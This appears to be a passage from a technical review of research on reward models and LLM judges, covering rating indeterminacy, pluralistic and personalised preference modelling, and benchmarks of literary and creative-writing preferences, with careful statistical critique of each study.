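Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study this problem for language models that act as judges. They call an item indeterminate if a rater could consider more than one rating correct or reasonable. The rater has to pick one of these ratings in a forced choice, but marks all of them in what they call a response set. They show that when a task has indeterminate items and no option for "maybe" or "tie", infinitely many patterns of response sets can produce the same forced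 choices.

This would do little harm if all judges resolved the uncertainty in the same way, but Guerdan and colleagues found that they differ widely. They asked several commercial language models to rate texts in both formats, and measured how often a model that had chosen the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For judgements of whether a summary was fluent, this figure ranged from 10% to 53%. Two judges could therefore consider the same ratings reasonable and still give different answers when forced to choose one.

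The researchers then tested what happens when a developer selects a judge by how well its forced choices match people's. They used 11 rating tasks, including factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. For each task, they compared the selected judge with the one that would have done best at a practical job, such as filtering out toxic text or estimating how common it is. In the worst case, a judge selected using the standard methods performed 31% worse than one selected by comparing response sets. On some tasks, both approaches led to the same judge.

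The datasets in this experiment contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of possible human response sets based on what they had measured in the language models. The 31% therefore shows how bad the problem could be if people resolve uncertainty about as variably as language models do. We would need response sets from people to know whether they do.

The paper recommends that developers who already have forced choices collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample, then use it to estimate the response sets for the remaining items. In the experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. Without such a sample, the best standard measure was usually KL divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which penalises a judge for ruling out ratings that some people gave. It did nearly as well as comparing response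 sets when at most about 20 to 30% of people who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one.

For comparisons between two responses, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a tie option. That would help with raters who have no preference, but a tie could mean both responses are good or both are useless. A rater who finds both acceptable but slightly prefers A would also cast the same vote as one who finds B unacceptable. To separate these cases, a developer could ask whether each response is acceptable and then which one the rater prefers.

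### What Malaysian raters found acceptable

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected people's judgements of acceptability. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups often see the same question differently. For example, a chatbot asked when the country became independent could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A benchmark with one correct label per prompt would mark one of these answers wrong.

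The study had 20 participants and used 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. For each prompt, three participants read three responses from different language models, marked each response as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context, and gave a short reason. They could accept all three responses or none.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, for instance, all three raters accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against obligations at work. A developer who kept only the most accepted response would discard the second.

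The 79% figure shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that particular prompts have several good answers. Participants marked 625 of the 963 responses (65%) as acceptable. If each participant had accepted each response with a probability of 65%, regardless of its content, two or more responses would still have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. Under a stricter rule that all three raters must accept a response, 21.5% of prompts had two or more acceptable responses, compared with about 18% by the same calculation.

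With three raters, we also can't tell whether most Malaysians would accept a response. If only 40% of people would accept it, at least two of three raters will still accept it 35% of the time. Chua and colleagues think the 79% figure is probably too low, because they assigned prompts at random and some raters may not have known the local background. They may be right, but participants also read in their instructions that there was no single correct answer, which may have made them more willing to accept responses.

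The researchers also argue that picking one winner distorts which responses seem popular. The response in position A won on 57 prompts and C on only 14, although A had majority approval on 79 prompts and C on 73. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers broke ties. Two or more responses tied for first on 44 prompts, and A won far more often than B (57 prompts to 36) despite slightly fewer acceptances overall (212 to 220). If ties went to the earlier letter, that would explain much of A's lead.

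The accepted responses weren't necessarily equally good. The raters in the Gaza example may have liked both responses equally, or they may have much preferred the practical advice. The study didn't measure how strongly they preferred one to the other, so a developer couldn't use its data to decide how far apart a reward model's scores for the two should be.

### Several correct answers in RewardBench 2

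Most prompts in RewardBench 2 come with one correct response, but those in a small section called Ties have several. For this section, Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. They wanted to know whether a reward model can recognise all the correct answers without strongly favouring some of them.

The score for this section combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second checks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

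Suppose a reward model scores three correct colours, red, green and violet, at 5, 3 and 2, and the wrong answer, brown, at 1. It passes the first test because all three score higher than brown. It fails the second because the gap between red and violet (3 points) is larger than the gap between violet and brown (1 point). A second model that scores the correct colours at 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 and brown at 1 passes both tests. Both models would have perfect ordinary pairwise accuracy if every pair contained one correct and one wrong answer.

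The difference affects what a chatbot learns. Changing violet to red increases the first model's reward more than changing brown to violet does, so optimising against that model could push the chatbot towards saying "red" every time. Malik and colleagues designed the second test to ensure that being correct earns more reward than settling on one correct answer.

Models that are good at finding the best response don't always do well on Ties. The model with the highest overall score in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b scored lower overall but reached 90.6 on Ties. A smaller Skywork model scored 96.6 at telling relevant responses from off-topic ones but only 67.4 on Ties.

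The second test lets a model score some correct answers higher than others, as long as the gap between them is smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers. If most people would rather read "red" than "indigo", for example, the model can score "red" higher. A model could therefore do well on Ties and also predict how people vote between correct answers.

Ties is easy to score because anyone can check which colours are in the rainbow. Raters would have to decide which necklace replies are acceptable, and the developer would need enough raters to be confident in the result. She could then apply the same two tests, requiring replies that nearly everyone accepts to score well above those that nearly everyone rejects. If nearly everyone accepts both necklace replies, a reward model could score either one higher without losing points.

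## Whole populations, groups and individuals as the standard

Every vote share describes a particular set of people. Suppose half of the raters in a study like detail and choose a long reply, A, 90% of the time. The other half like brevity and choose A only 10% of the time. The pooled vote share for A is 50%. A reward model that predicts 50% is right about the raters as a whole, but its prediction is 40 points too low for the first group and 40 points too high for the second.

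Scoring a reward model against pooled votes doesn't reveal disagreement between groups of raters. If one group prefers a response 90% of the time and another group of equal size prefers it 10% of the time, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25. No model can do better without information about the rater. A model given each rater's group could forecast 0.9 or 0.1 and score 0.09.

The pooled share also depends on the mix of people. If 80% of a chatbot's users like detail, 74% of their choices will go to A, so a model that matches the raters perfectly will be off by 24 percentage points for the users. The mix can change over time. Freedman (2026) imagines in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that researchers had built a widely used AI system in 1956 and aligned it with their own values. Those values would still shape its behaviour today.

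A developer has to choose whose preferences a reward model should predict. The standard can be everyone pooled, a demographic group, a latent group (people who share a taste or belief that the dataset doesn't record) or a single person.

### What pooling loses

Raters' tastes are usually hidden context, but a dataset may record their age or nationality. Suppose half the raters in the example are older and half are younger, and that 70% of the older raters like detail while 70% of the younger raters like brevity. Older raters then choose A 66% of the time and younger raters 34%.

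| What the model knows about the rater | Best forecast for A | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.693 |
| Age group | 66% or 34% | 0.641 |
| Taste for detail or brevity | 90% or 10% | 0.325 |

Pooling all raters adds 0.368 to the log loss compared with knowing each rater's taste. Knowing only the rater's age removes 0.052 of this, or 14%. The other 0.316 comes from differences in taste between people of the same age.

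Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the general formula:

I(Y; B) = I(Y; G) + I(Y; B | G)

Here Y is a person's choice, B is the belief or interpretation behind it, and G is a recorded label such as age. I is mutual information, here the average reduction in log loss. The left side, I(Y; B), is the gain from knowing a person's belief. On the right, I(Y; G) is the gain from knowing their label, and I(Y; B | G) is the further gain from learning their belief once the label is known. The formula assumes that the label is related to the choice only through the belief. Demographic labels can therefore recover the differences between labelled groups, but not those within them.

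The part of the disagreement that lies between groups is easy to estimate and can be small. Li, Song and colleagues used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys in the United States, and DICES-990, in which people rated 990 chatbot conversations for safety. Knowing a respondent's political party would reduce log loss by about 0.024 on an average OpinionQA question, and knowing a rater's race would reduce it by about 0.040 on DICES-990.

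The part within groups is much harder to measure, because nobody observes the raters' beliefs. In the example, the same votes could come from raters who never waver, with 66% of older and 34% of younger raters always choosing A. The part within age groups would then be 0.641 instead of 0.316. If all raters of the same age had the same odds of choosing A, that part would be zero. With one vote per person, the data fit all three cases equally well, for the same reason that a split vote fits both a wavering population and a divided one.

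### Belief-grouped optimisation

Li, Song and colleagues train a language model to describe the beliefs behind people's answers. Given a question, the model lists up to four beliefs. It estimates how common each one is and which demographic labels its holders have, then predicts how they would answer. The overall forecast is the average of these predictions, weighted by how common each belief is.

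During training, the method has to work out which prediction each recorded answer should update. Suppose the model has already found the two tastes in the example, and a younger rater chooses A. Most younger raters like brevity, but people who like brevity rarely choose A. By Bayes' rule, there is a 79% chance that this rater likes detail, so her vote counts mostly towards the prediction for people who like detail. If the method grouped votes by age, her vote would count only towards the prediction for younger raters.

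The model might never generate a rare belief by itself, so during training it writes some lists after receiving four people's answers. It earns a reward if those lists also predict the answers of four other people. After training, it receives only the question. The researchers call the method Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO).

The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between forecasts and people's answers for the larger of the two trained language models. Lower is better. The columns for party and race show the divergence between the forecast for each group and that group's answers, averaged over groups.

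| Training method | OpinionQA, pooled | OpinionQA, by party | DICES, pooled | DICES, by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on pooled answers | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.056 |
| Fine-tuning on answers by label | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| GDPO, an earlier group-based method | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| BGPO | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

BGPO has the lowest error in every column. Fine-tuning on race labels made the forecasts for racial groups on DICES less accurate than ignoring race did. For the group that each method predicted worst, the error was 0.098 when race was ignored, 0.147 after fine-tuning on race labels, and 0.078 with BGPO.

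BGPO also nearly halved the error on pooled answers, so its better forecasts for groups may come largely from better forecasts in general. But it did learn something about group differences. On a separate measure, it captured 56% of the information in the party labels and 28% in the race labels, while no other method captured more than 22% for party or 1% for race. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because BGPO can generate about 13,600 tokens per question at each training step, compared with 4,100 for the other reinforcement learning methods.

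None of this shows that the beliefs on the lists are real. To test that, the researchers simulated raters who chose objects in a picture by one of four rules, such as "pick the red one". Each rater's labels matched their rule only 70% of the time. BGPO still sorted the choices by rule almost perfectly. Its error for the rarest rule was 0.02, compared with 0.36 for fine-tuning on labels.

BGPO's lists were less reliable for real people. For a painting of a ruined city, BGPO estimated that 37% of viewers held a belief that would lead them to choose "sadness", but nobody in the data had chosen it. Only a few people had labelled each painting in each language, so this isn't conclusive, but it shows that BGPO can plausibly describe a group that may not exist. The two tests on text used survey answers and safety ratings, so we don't know how well BGPO would predict choices between chatbot responses.

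### Ensembles that match the vote shares

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes small sets of reward functions, or ensembles, that represent differences between people without describing any groups. The paper calls a weighted ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals A's share of the votes. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and the vote share.

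A fairly small set can come close to perfect calibration. If we could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, each with a consistent ranking, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers one of the two responses. With ten people, the error is at most 0.025, however large the population. But developers can't observe people's complete rankings. The paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set from vote shares alone is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even for a single prompt.

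The researchers therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the error that remains, readjusting the weights after each addition. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single reward model that always predicts the majority preference.

That baseline is easy to beat, because a model that puts all its weight on A has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60-40 pair. A single Bradley-Terry model could avoid this error by keeping the two scores about 0.4 apart, so the comparison doesn't show that several reward functions predict vote shares better than one well-calibrated model. A clearer advantage of ensembles is that they can reproduce a majority cycle.

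The functions needn't correspond to real groups of people, because different ensembles can match every pairwise vote share and still give different estimates of how many people like a response best. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend asking people to rank larger sets of responses.

### Candidate responses that are too similar

Vote shares also depend on which responses people see. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss. Half the population would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and half a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular and one is kinder, nearly everyone may choose the kinder one. No method could then detect the split over religion from these votes, even with a complete record of who voted for what.

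Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. People chose between an ordinary chatbot response and three that the researchers had selected to express different values. These values ranged from traditional to secular on one scale, and from security to self-expression on another.

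People in every country varied widely on both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores. The survey probably exaggerates how much people disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the responses to bring out these differences and excluded choices of the ordinary response from their main analysis.

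Sampling more responses from the same model does little to widen the range of values they express. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming particular values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

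They then tested whether a chatbot could learn each set of values from the two kinds of candidate responses. Chatbots fine-tuned on ordinary candidates did little better than chance against the original model, while those fine-tuned on the diverse candidates won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. A language model both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that ordinary candidates carry too little information about these values, but it doesn't show how well a chatbot would learn them from people's votes.

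The team used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset is better suited than PRISM to studying both individuals and vote shares. However, the vote shares come from choices between unusually varied responses, so a developer shouldn't assume that people would be as divided over the responses a chatbot normally produces.

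### Reward models for one person

A separate reward model for every user would need far more votes than most people are willing to give. Low-rank reward models reduce the number by assuming that people's preferences combine a few shared ingredients:

r_u(response) = w_u1 × r_1(response) + … + w_uK × r_K(response)

The functions r_1 to r_K are the same for everyone, and only the weights w are specific to user u. If r_1 rewards detail and r_2 rewards warmth, a user who likes brief, warm replies might have weights of −1 and 2. In practice, the functions rarely have such clear meanings. A developer learns them from many people's choices, then keeps them fixed and estimates only K weights for each new user. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that ten comparisons are enough to infer these weights.

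A more recent study co-authored by Freedman, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about whether the weights help. The researchers split each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it. They could then set the deviation to zero and measure how much accuracy they lost.

For 200 English-speaking users in the Community Alignment dataset, the personalised model chose the preferred response about 67% of the time, three percentage points more than the general reward model it started from. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of the improvement came from learning what these users had in common. Limiting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons did not change this result.

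The researchers also tested 60 new users, learning the personal part from between 5 and 50 comparisons each.

| Comparisons per new user | Accuracy with shared weights | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The losses are about the size of the variation between runs, but personal weights didn't help at any number of comparisons.

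To check that the method can find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect strong, simple differences from little data, but it could still miss weaker ones, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent. Average accuracy could also hide a benefit for a few people. If personal weights raised accuracy by ten points for one user in a hundred, the average would rise by only a tenth of a point.

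The result is surprising for Community Alignment, which used varied candidate responses to bring out differences between people. Individual users may not choose consistently enough for a model to learn what distinguishes them. Alternatively, a person's preferences may vary with the topic, so weights learned from some conversations don't carry over to others. Asking the same people to judge some pairs twice would help to distinguish between these explanations.

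Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code for LoRe, a well-known low-rank method. The code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could use the punctuation to identify the chosen response, and it reached about 98% accuracy. After the researchers corrected the format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the general reward model. They report that LoRe's creators confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

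Other tests of personalisation give higher figures, but they measure different things. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets, using a model tuned with only one example per person. *Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports a best result of 75.9%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on questions about lifestyle. For each question, Ma, Gao and colleagues had a language model write one answer that met the user's recorded criteria and another that deliberately avoided them.

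Gemini got this result without any information about the user, so it can't have been adapting to individuals. Ma and colleagues suggest that the personal criteria partly overlap with what people want in general. Their human evaluation supports this, since the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of five for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Gemini-3-Flash also wrote all the answers, which may have given it an advantage. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a model predicts some people better than others.

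A better test would score each user's choices with their own reward model, the shared model and the model of another randomly chosen user. Eldagla and colleagues compared users' own models with those of other users. With simulated users, a person's own model was 40 points more accurate than someone else's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

### Whose preferences to use

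Pooling is the cheapest option, and it suits a developer who has to give everyone the same response. Its main weakness is that it barely penalises a model for mispredicting a small group's preferences. Suppose 90% of people always choose A and 10% always choose B. A model that forecasts 1.0 for A has an expected Brier score only 0.01 worse than one that forecasts 0.9, although it is wrong about everyone in the minority.

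Giving each group equal weight would raise this penalty, but the best single forecast would then be 0.5, as if the minority were half the population. Each minority member would have nine times as much influence as each majority member. That may be reasonable when a bad response would harm the minority much more, but it is a decision about fairness that the developer can't derive from the votes.

Scoring each demographic group separately shows which groups a reward model serves badly, but using group membership to predict what an individual wants is risky. In the example with older and younger raters, a chatbot that gave every older user the long reply would go against their choice 34% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that language models often produce stereotypes when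 told to adopt a group's perspective.

Narrower groups reduce stereotyping, but each group has fewer votes. DICES-990 has about 73 ratings per conversation. If these came equally from five groups, each group would have about 15. In a group that was evenly divided, the observed vote share would typically differ from the true 50% by 13 percentage points.

Latent groups avoid demographic stereotypes and can include people whom no recorded label distinguishes, but it is hard to check whether such a group exists or to object to its description. An ensemble can lose minority views if a developer removes reward functions that often disagree with the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* suggests removing extreme outliers this way, but disagreement with the population doesn't distinguish a harmful view from a merely unpopular one.

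Using one person as the standard gives each person a separate reward model, even someone whose preferences nobody else shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* raises the concern that extreme personalisation would create echo chambers, and deliberately keeps its ensembles small. This concern is serious for political questions, but much less so for preferences about how long a reply should be.

Personal reward models can also serve a whole population. Freedman proposes a "jury" of these models that ranks a chatbot's candidate responses and picks one by a stated voting rule. A developer can then see whose preferences decided the outcome, and can estimate weights for new people to update the jury as values change. So far, Freedman has tried this only with simulated people from different centuries. The jury also depends on personal weights that predict people's choices, and the tests on PRISM and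 Community Alignment did not find such weights.

Unstable preferences are a problem for every standard, but pooling many people's votes averages out their individual inconsistencies. A standard based on one person relies on only her own few choices. If a user chooses the short reply 60% of the time, there is a 32% chance that she will choose the long one in most of five comparisons and so appear to prefer long replies.

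People's inconsistency also limits how accurate a personal model can be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked to choose again three days later made the same choice 68% of the time. If we ignore ties and memory, even a model with the exact probability of each person's choice on every pair could predict only 68 to 80% of their choices. Personalisation may therefore add little to a shared reward model that already predicts 67%.

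## Creative writing

Readers choosing between two short literary texts agree only slightly more often than chance. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each read 100 pairs of 150-word passages and picked the passage they preferred in each pair. Most passages came from novels, poems and an online writing forum, and language models wrote the rest. Three people judged every pair, and the average κ was 0.14. If readers picked each side about half the time, two of them agreed on roughly 57% of pairs.

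Low agreement could mean that people have different tastes in literature, or that each of them would choose differently on another day. Psychologists who study aesthetics have a standard way to tell these two explanations apart, though they have mostly used it on faces and paintings.

### Shared taste, private taste and error

Hönekopp introduced the method in 2006 for ratings of facial attractiveness, and Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied it to abstract art. It treats each rating as a sum:

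rating = overall average + picture + person + (person × picture) + error

The picture term is how much people in general like this picture, and the person term is how generously this person rates everything. The person × picture term is how much she likes this picture beyond what the first two would predict. Error is whatever changes when she rates the same picture again. Shared taste is the variance of the picture term, and private taste is the variance of the person × picture term. Hönekopp's beholder index compares them:

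beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

Leder and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale and repeat the ratings a week later. The table shows the results for those who rated by their own taste.

| Share of variance | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 16% | 45% |
| Private taste | 47% | 26% |
| Generosity of the person | 13% | 10% |
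| Error | 23% | 18% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The second session is needed to separate private taste from error. If each woman had rated each painting only once, the two would have been a combined 69% of the variance, and the beholder index could have been anything from 0, if that share were all error, to 0.81, if it were all private taste. Similarly, a single vote per rater doesn't show whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because their own judgments are inconsistent.

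The beholder index leaves out error, so it can be high even when people's ratings are inconsistent. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' first and second ratings had an average correlation of only 0.49. Private taste made up 59 to 75% of the stable variance, depending on the style of singing or speech, but much of the total variance wasn't stable.

The index also depends on what people rate. Hönekopp warned that a set of similar items makes taste look more private than it is, since there are few differences in quality to agree about. Leder and colleagues therefore included some paintings that an earlier group had rated high and some it had rated low. Similarly, readers should mostly agree when one story is gripping and the other is incoherent, and agree much less when both are competent. So we can't say how much of literary taste is shared without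 saying which texts people are comparing.

Dataset builders sometimes hope to get agreement by telling raters to set their own taste aside. Leder and colleagues asked half of the women in their study to rate how much other people would like each picture. This lowered the beholder index from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces, but only from 0.74 to 0.68 for paintings. People seem to have a rough idea of which faces others find attractive, but much less idea of which abstract paintings they like.

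### Evidence of private taste in LiteraryTaste

Nobody in LiteraryTaste judged the same pair twice, so we can't directly separate labelling error from real differences in preference in its votes. But reward models can provide indirect evidence. If two readers agree on 57% of pairs, a model that knows nothing about the reader can predict individual choices with at most about 69% accuracy. A model trained on one reader's choices could exceed that limit only if that reader had stable tastes that differed from other readers'.

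Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of her pairs and tested it on the other ten. These models averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a model that learned and predicted majority choices. The 75.8% is inflated, which weakens the comparison as evidence of individual taste. The researchers tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, which raises the score a lot when there are only ten test pairs. Someone who predicted all ten by tossing coins, and did this ten times, would get a best score of 74% on average.

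Successive rounds of training give similar predictions, so the real exaggeration is smaller than this. It still affects the personal models more than the majority model, which had about 200 test pairs each time, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the low agreement comes from personal taste.

### Upvotes as labels in LitBench

Most creative writing benchmarks need one "correct" label per pair and don't try to measure personal taste, so their builders look for pairs where such a label seems defensible.

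Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took their labels from r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The story with more upvotes is the "chosen" one. Several filters make this less arbitrary:

- Each story has at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The gap in upvotes is at least 25% of the winner's total.
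- The winner appeared later than the loser. Early stories have longer to collect upvotes, so a late winner probably didn't win on timing.
- The winner is the longer story about as often as the shorter one. Before this step, the longer story won 65% of the time.

LitBench's test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 onwards, and its training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories. (The public copy of the test set on Hugging Face, *LitBench-Test*, lists 2,381 pairs.) A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the older pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time. So did a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text instead of giving a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on this data, reached 73%.

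An accuracy of 78% shows that Reddit's readers share some tastes and that a model can learn them. It isn't clear how much higher a model could score, because some labels are little better than chance. A story with 14 upvotes can count as the winner over one with 10. If two equally popular stories had 24 upvotes between them, they would differ by at least four upvotes 54% of the time.

Upvotes also differ from a direct choice between two stories, because a reader can upvote both or neither, and most don't vote at all. Suppose 1,000 people read two stories. Fifty love the first and upvote it, and the rest dislike it. Everyone mildly enjoys the second, but only 20 upvote it. The first story is labelled as preferred, although 95% of readers would have chosen the second. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately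 male and educated.

To check the filters, the researchers trained small reward models on less filtered data. Accuracy on LitBench levelled off at 65% without the timing filter, and at 70% with the timing filter but without the length filter. However, the test set was filtered the same way, so a model trained on similarly filtered data has an advantage even if the filters don't bring the labels closer to what readers prefer.

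Fein and colleagues ran a separate, more informative test with new readers. They had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and scored the stories with their reward model. For each prompt, between 10 and 13 crowd workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. The model's scores carry over to new stories, but the gap is modest for a comparison between the two ends of its ranking. Stories by the same language model may be too alike for readers to agree on which is better, which would fit Hönekopp's warning about similar items.

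### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) used trained raters instead of crowd workers. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by language models. It covers fiction, poetry and scripts, as well as product manuals and meeting minutes. The researchers removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, so that the texts in each pair would differ only in qualities such as originality, style and emotional effect.

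Eleven professional raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours, during which they discussed their disagreements over 50 practice texts. They then scored each text from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

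The last condition didn't work very well. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer (962 and 792).

| Reward model | Reasons before judging | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
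| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four standard reward models average 52.7%, which Ying and colleagues call indistinguishable from guessing. That is fair for most of the models, but RM-Mistral-7B scores 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance. The average is also slightly doubtful, because AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average. Someone probably copied most of a row by mistake.

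Ying and colleagues conclude that models may need to reason in words to judge writing. The evidence is thin because it rests on one reasoning model. The other two did no better in English than RM-Mistral-7B, and one of them is the same size as the best one. General-purpose language models with reasoning had no consistent advantage as judges either. On LitBench, training a generative reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%.

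Reasoning in words might even be a handicap if readers agree about qualities that are hard to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected signs of success, such as upvotes, awards and book deals, for 2.8 million texts. They compared models trained on the texts themselves with models given only scores on written criteria and simple automatic checks. In a group of fields that includes creative writing, the criteria and checks captured 61 to 85% of the preference that the full models could predict. The rest was shared taste that the researchers couldn't turn into criteria. Their analysis doesn't separate private taste from noise.

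### What an agreement filter measures

WritingPreferenceBench keeps only pairs that its raters agreed on, so differences in personal taste can't explain a low score. If a fraction f of its labels were random, the highest expected score would be 1 − f/2. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8% in English, so at most about 36% of the English labels can be random, and a perfect model would score at least 81.8%. Models that score near 50% are therefore missing something the raters had in common.

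The argument depends on how strict the filter is. When three raters each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them always agree, so the two-of-three rule removes pairs only when a rater calls a tie. The score gap does most of the filtering, but a pair can meet it even when one rater disagrees. If two raters put the first text two points ahead and the third puts it one point behind, the first text still leads by one point on average.

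A reward model with a low score may still be able to judge quality, but by the taste of people other than the raters. The raters had learned to give predictable writing a 2 at most, whereas a model trained on the choices of ordinary chatbot users may favour that kind of writing.

Some of the failures come from the order of the texts rather than from taste. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language model judges on 526 of the pairs and found accuracies of 51 to 64%. When the researchers swapped the two texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position again on 62% of pairs, reversing its verdict. Its accuracy on those pairs is 50%, because it was right in only one of the two orders. Its overall accuracy of 58% therefore implies that it was right on about 72% of the remaining pairs. Kimi-K2.6 reversed its verdict on only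 11% of pairs, yet it agreed with the raters on just 57% of the rest. This suggests that text order is largely to blame for DeepSeek's errors, but that Kimi's are more likely to come from a different standard.

High accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench is no evidence of how a reward model scores the pairs that the filter removed. Suppose readers are evenly divided over two competent poems. One reward model might score them almost equally, while another might score one much higher because it is longer. This difference would not affect the models' accuracy on the benchmark, which excludes such pairs. But a chatbot trained with the second model would learn to write longer poems for everyone.

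When developers build a creative writing benchmark by keeping pairs with a large gap in scores, they create the kind of varied collection in which shared taste looks strongest. Agreement within the benchmark therefore doesn't show that people mostly agree about writing.

### Expert and lay readers

LitBench's labels come from a crowd and WritingPreferenceBench's from professionals, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The results of studies that compare human and machine writing seem to depend on who is reading. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists two studies in which average readers preferred the machine's texts, in one case over texts by canonical authors such as Shakespeare, and two in which literary experts preferred texts by professional writers.

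Marco and colleagues looked for an explanation in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion, and trained a model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader rated higher. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in their models. One group, mainly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mainly experts, gave more weight to how themes develop, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story.

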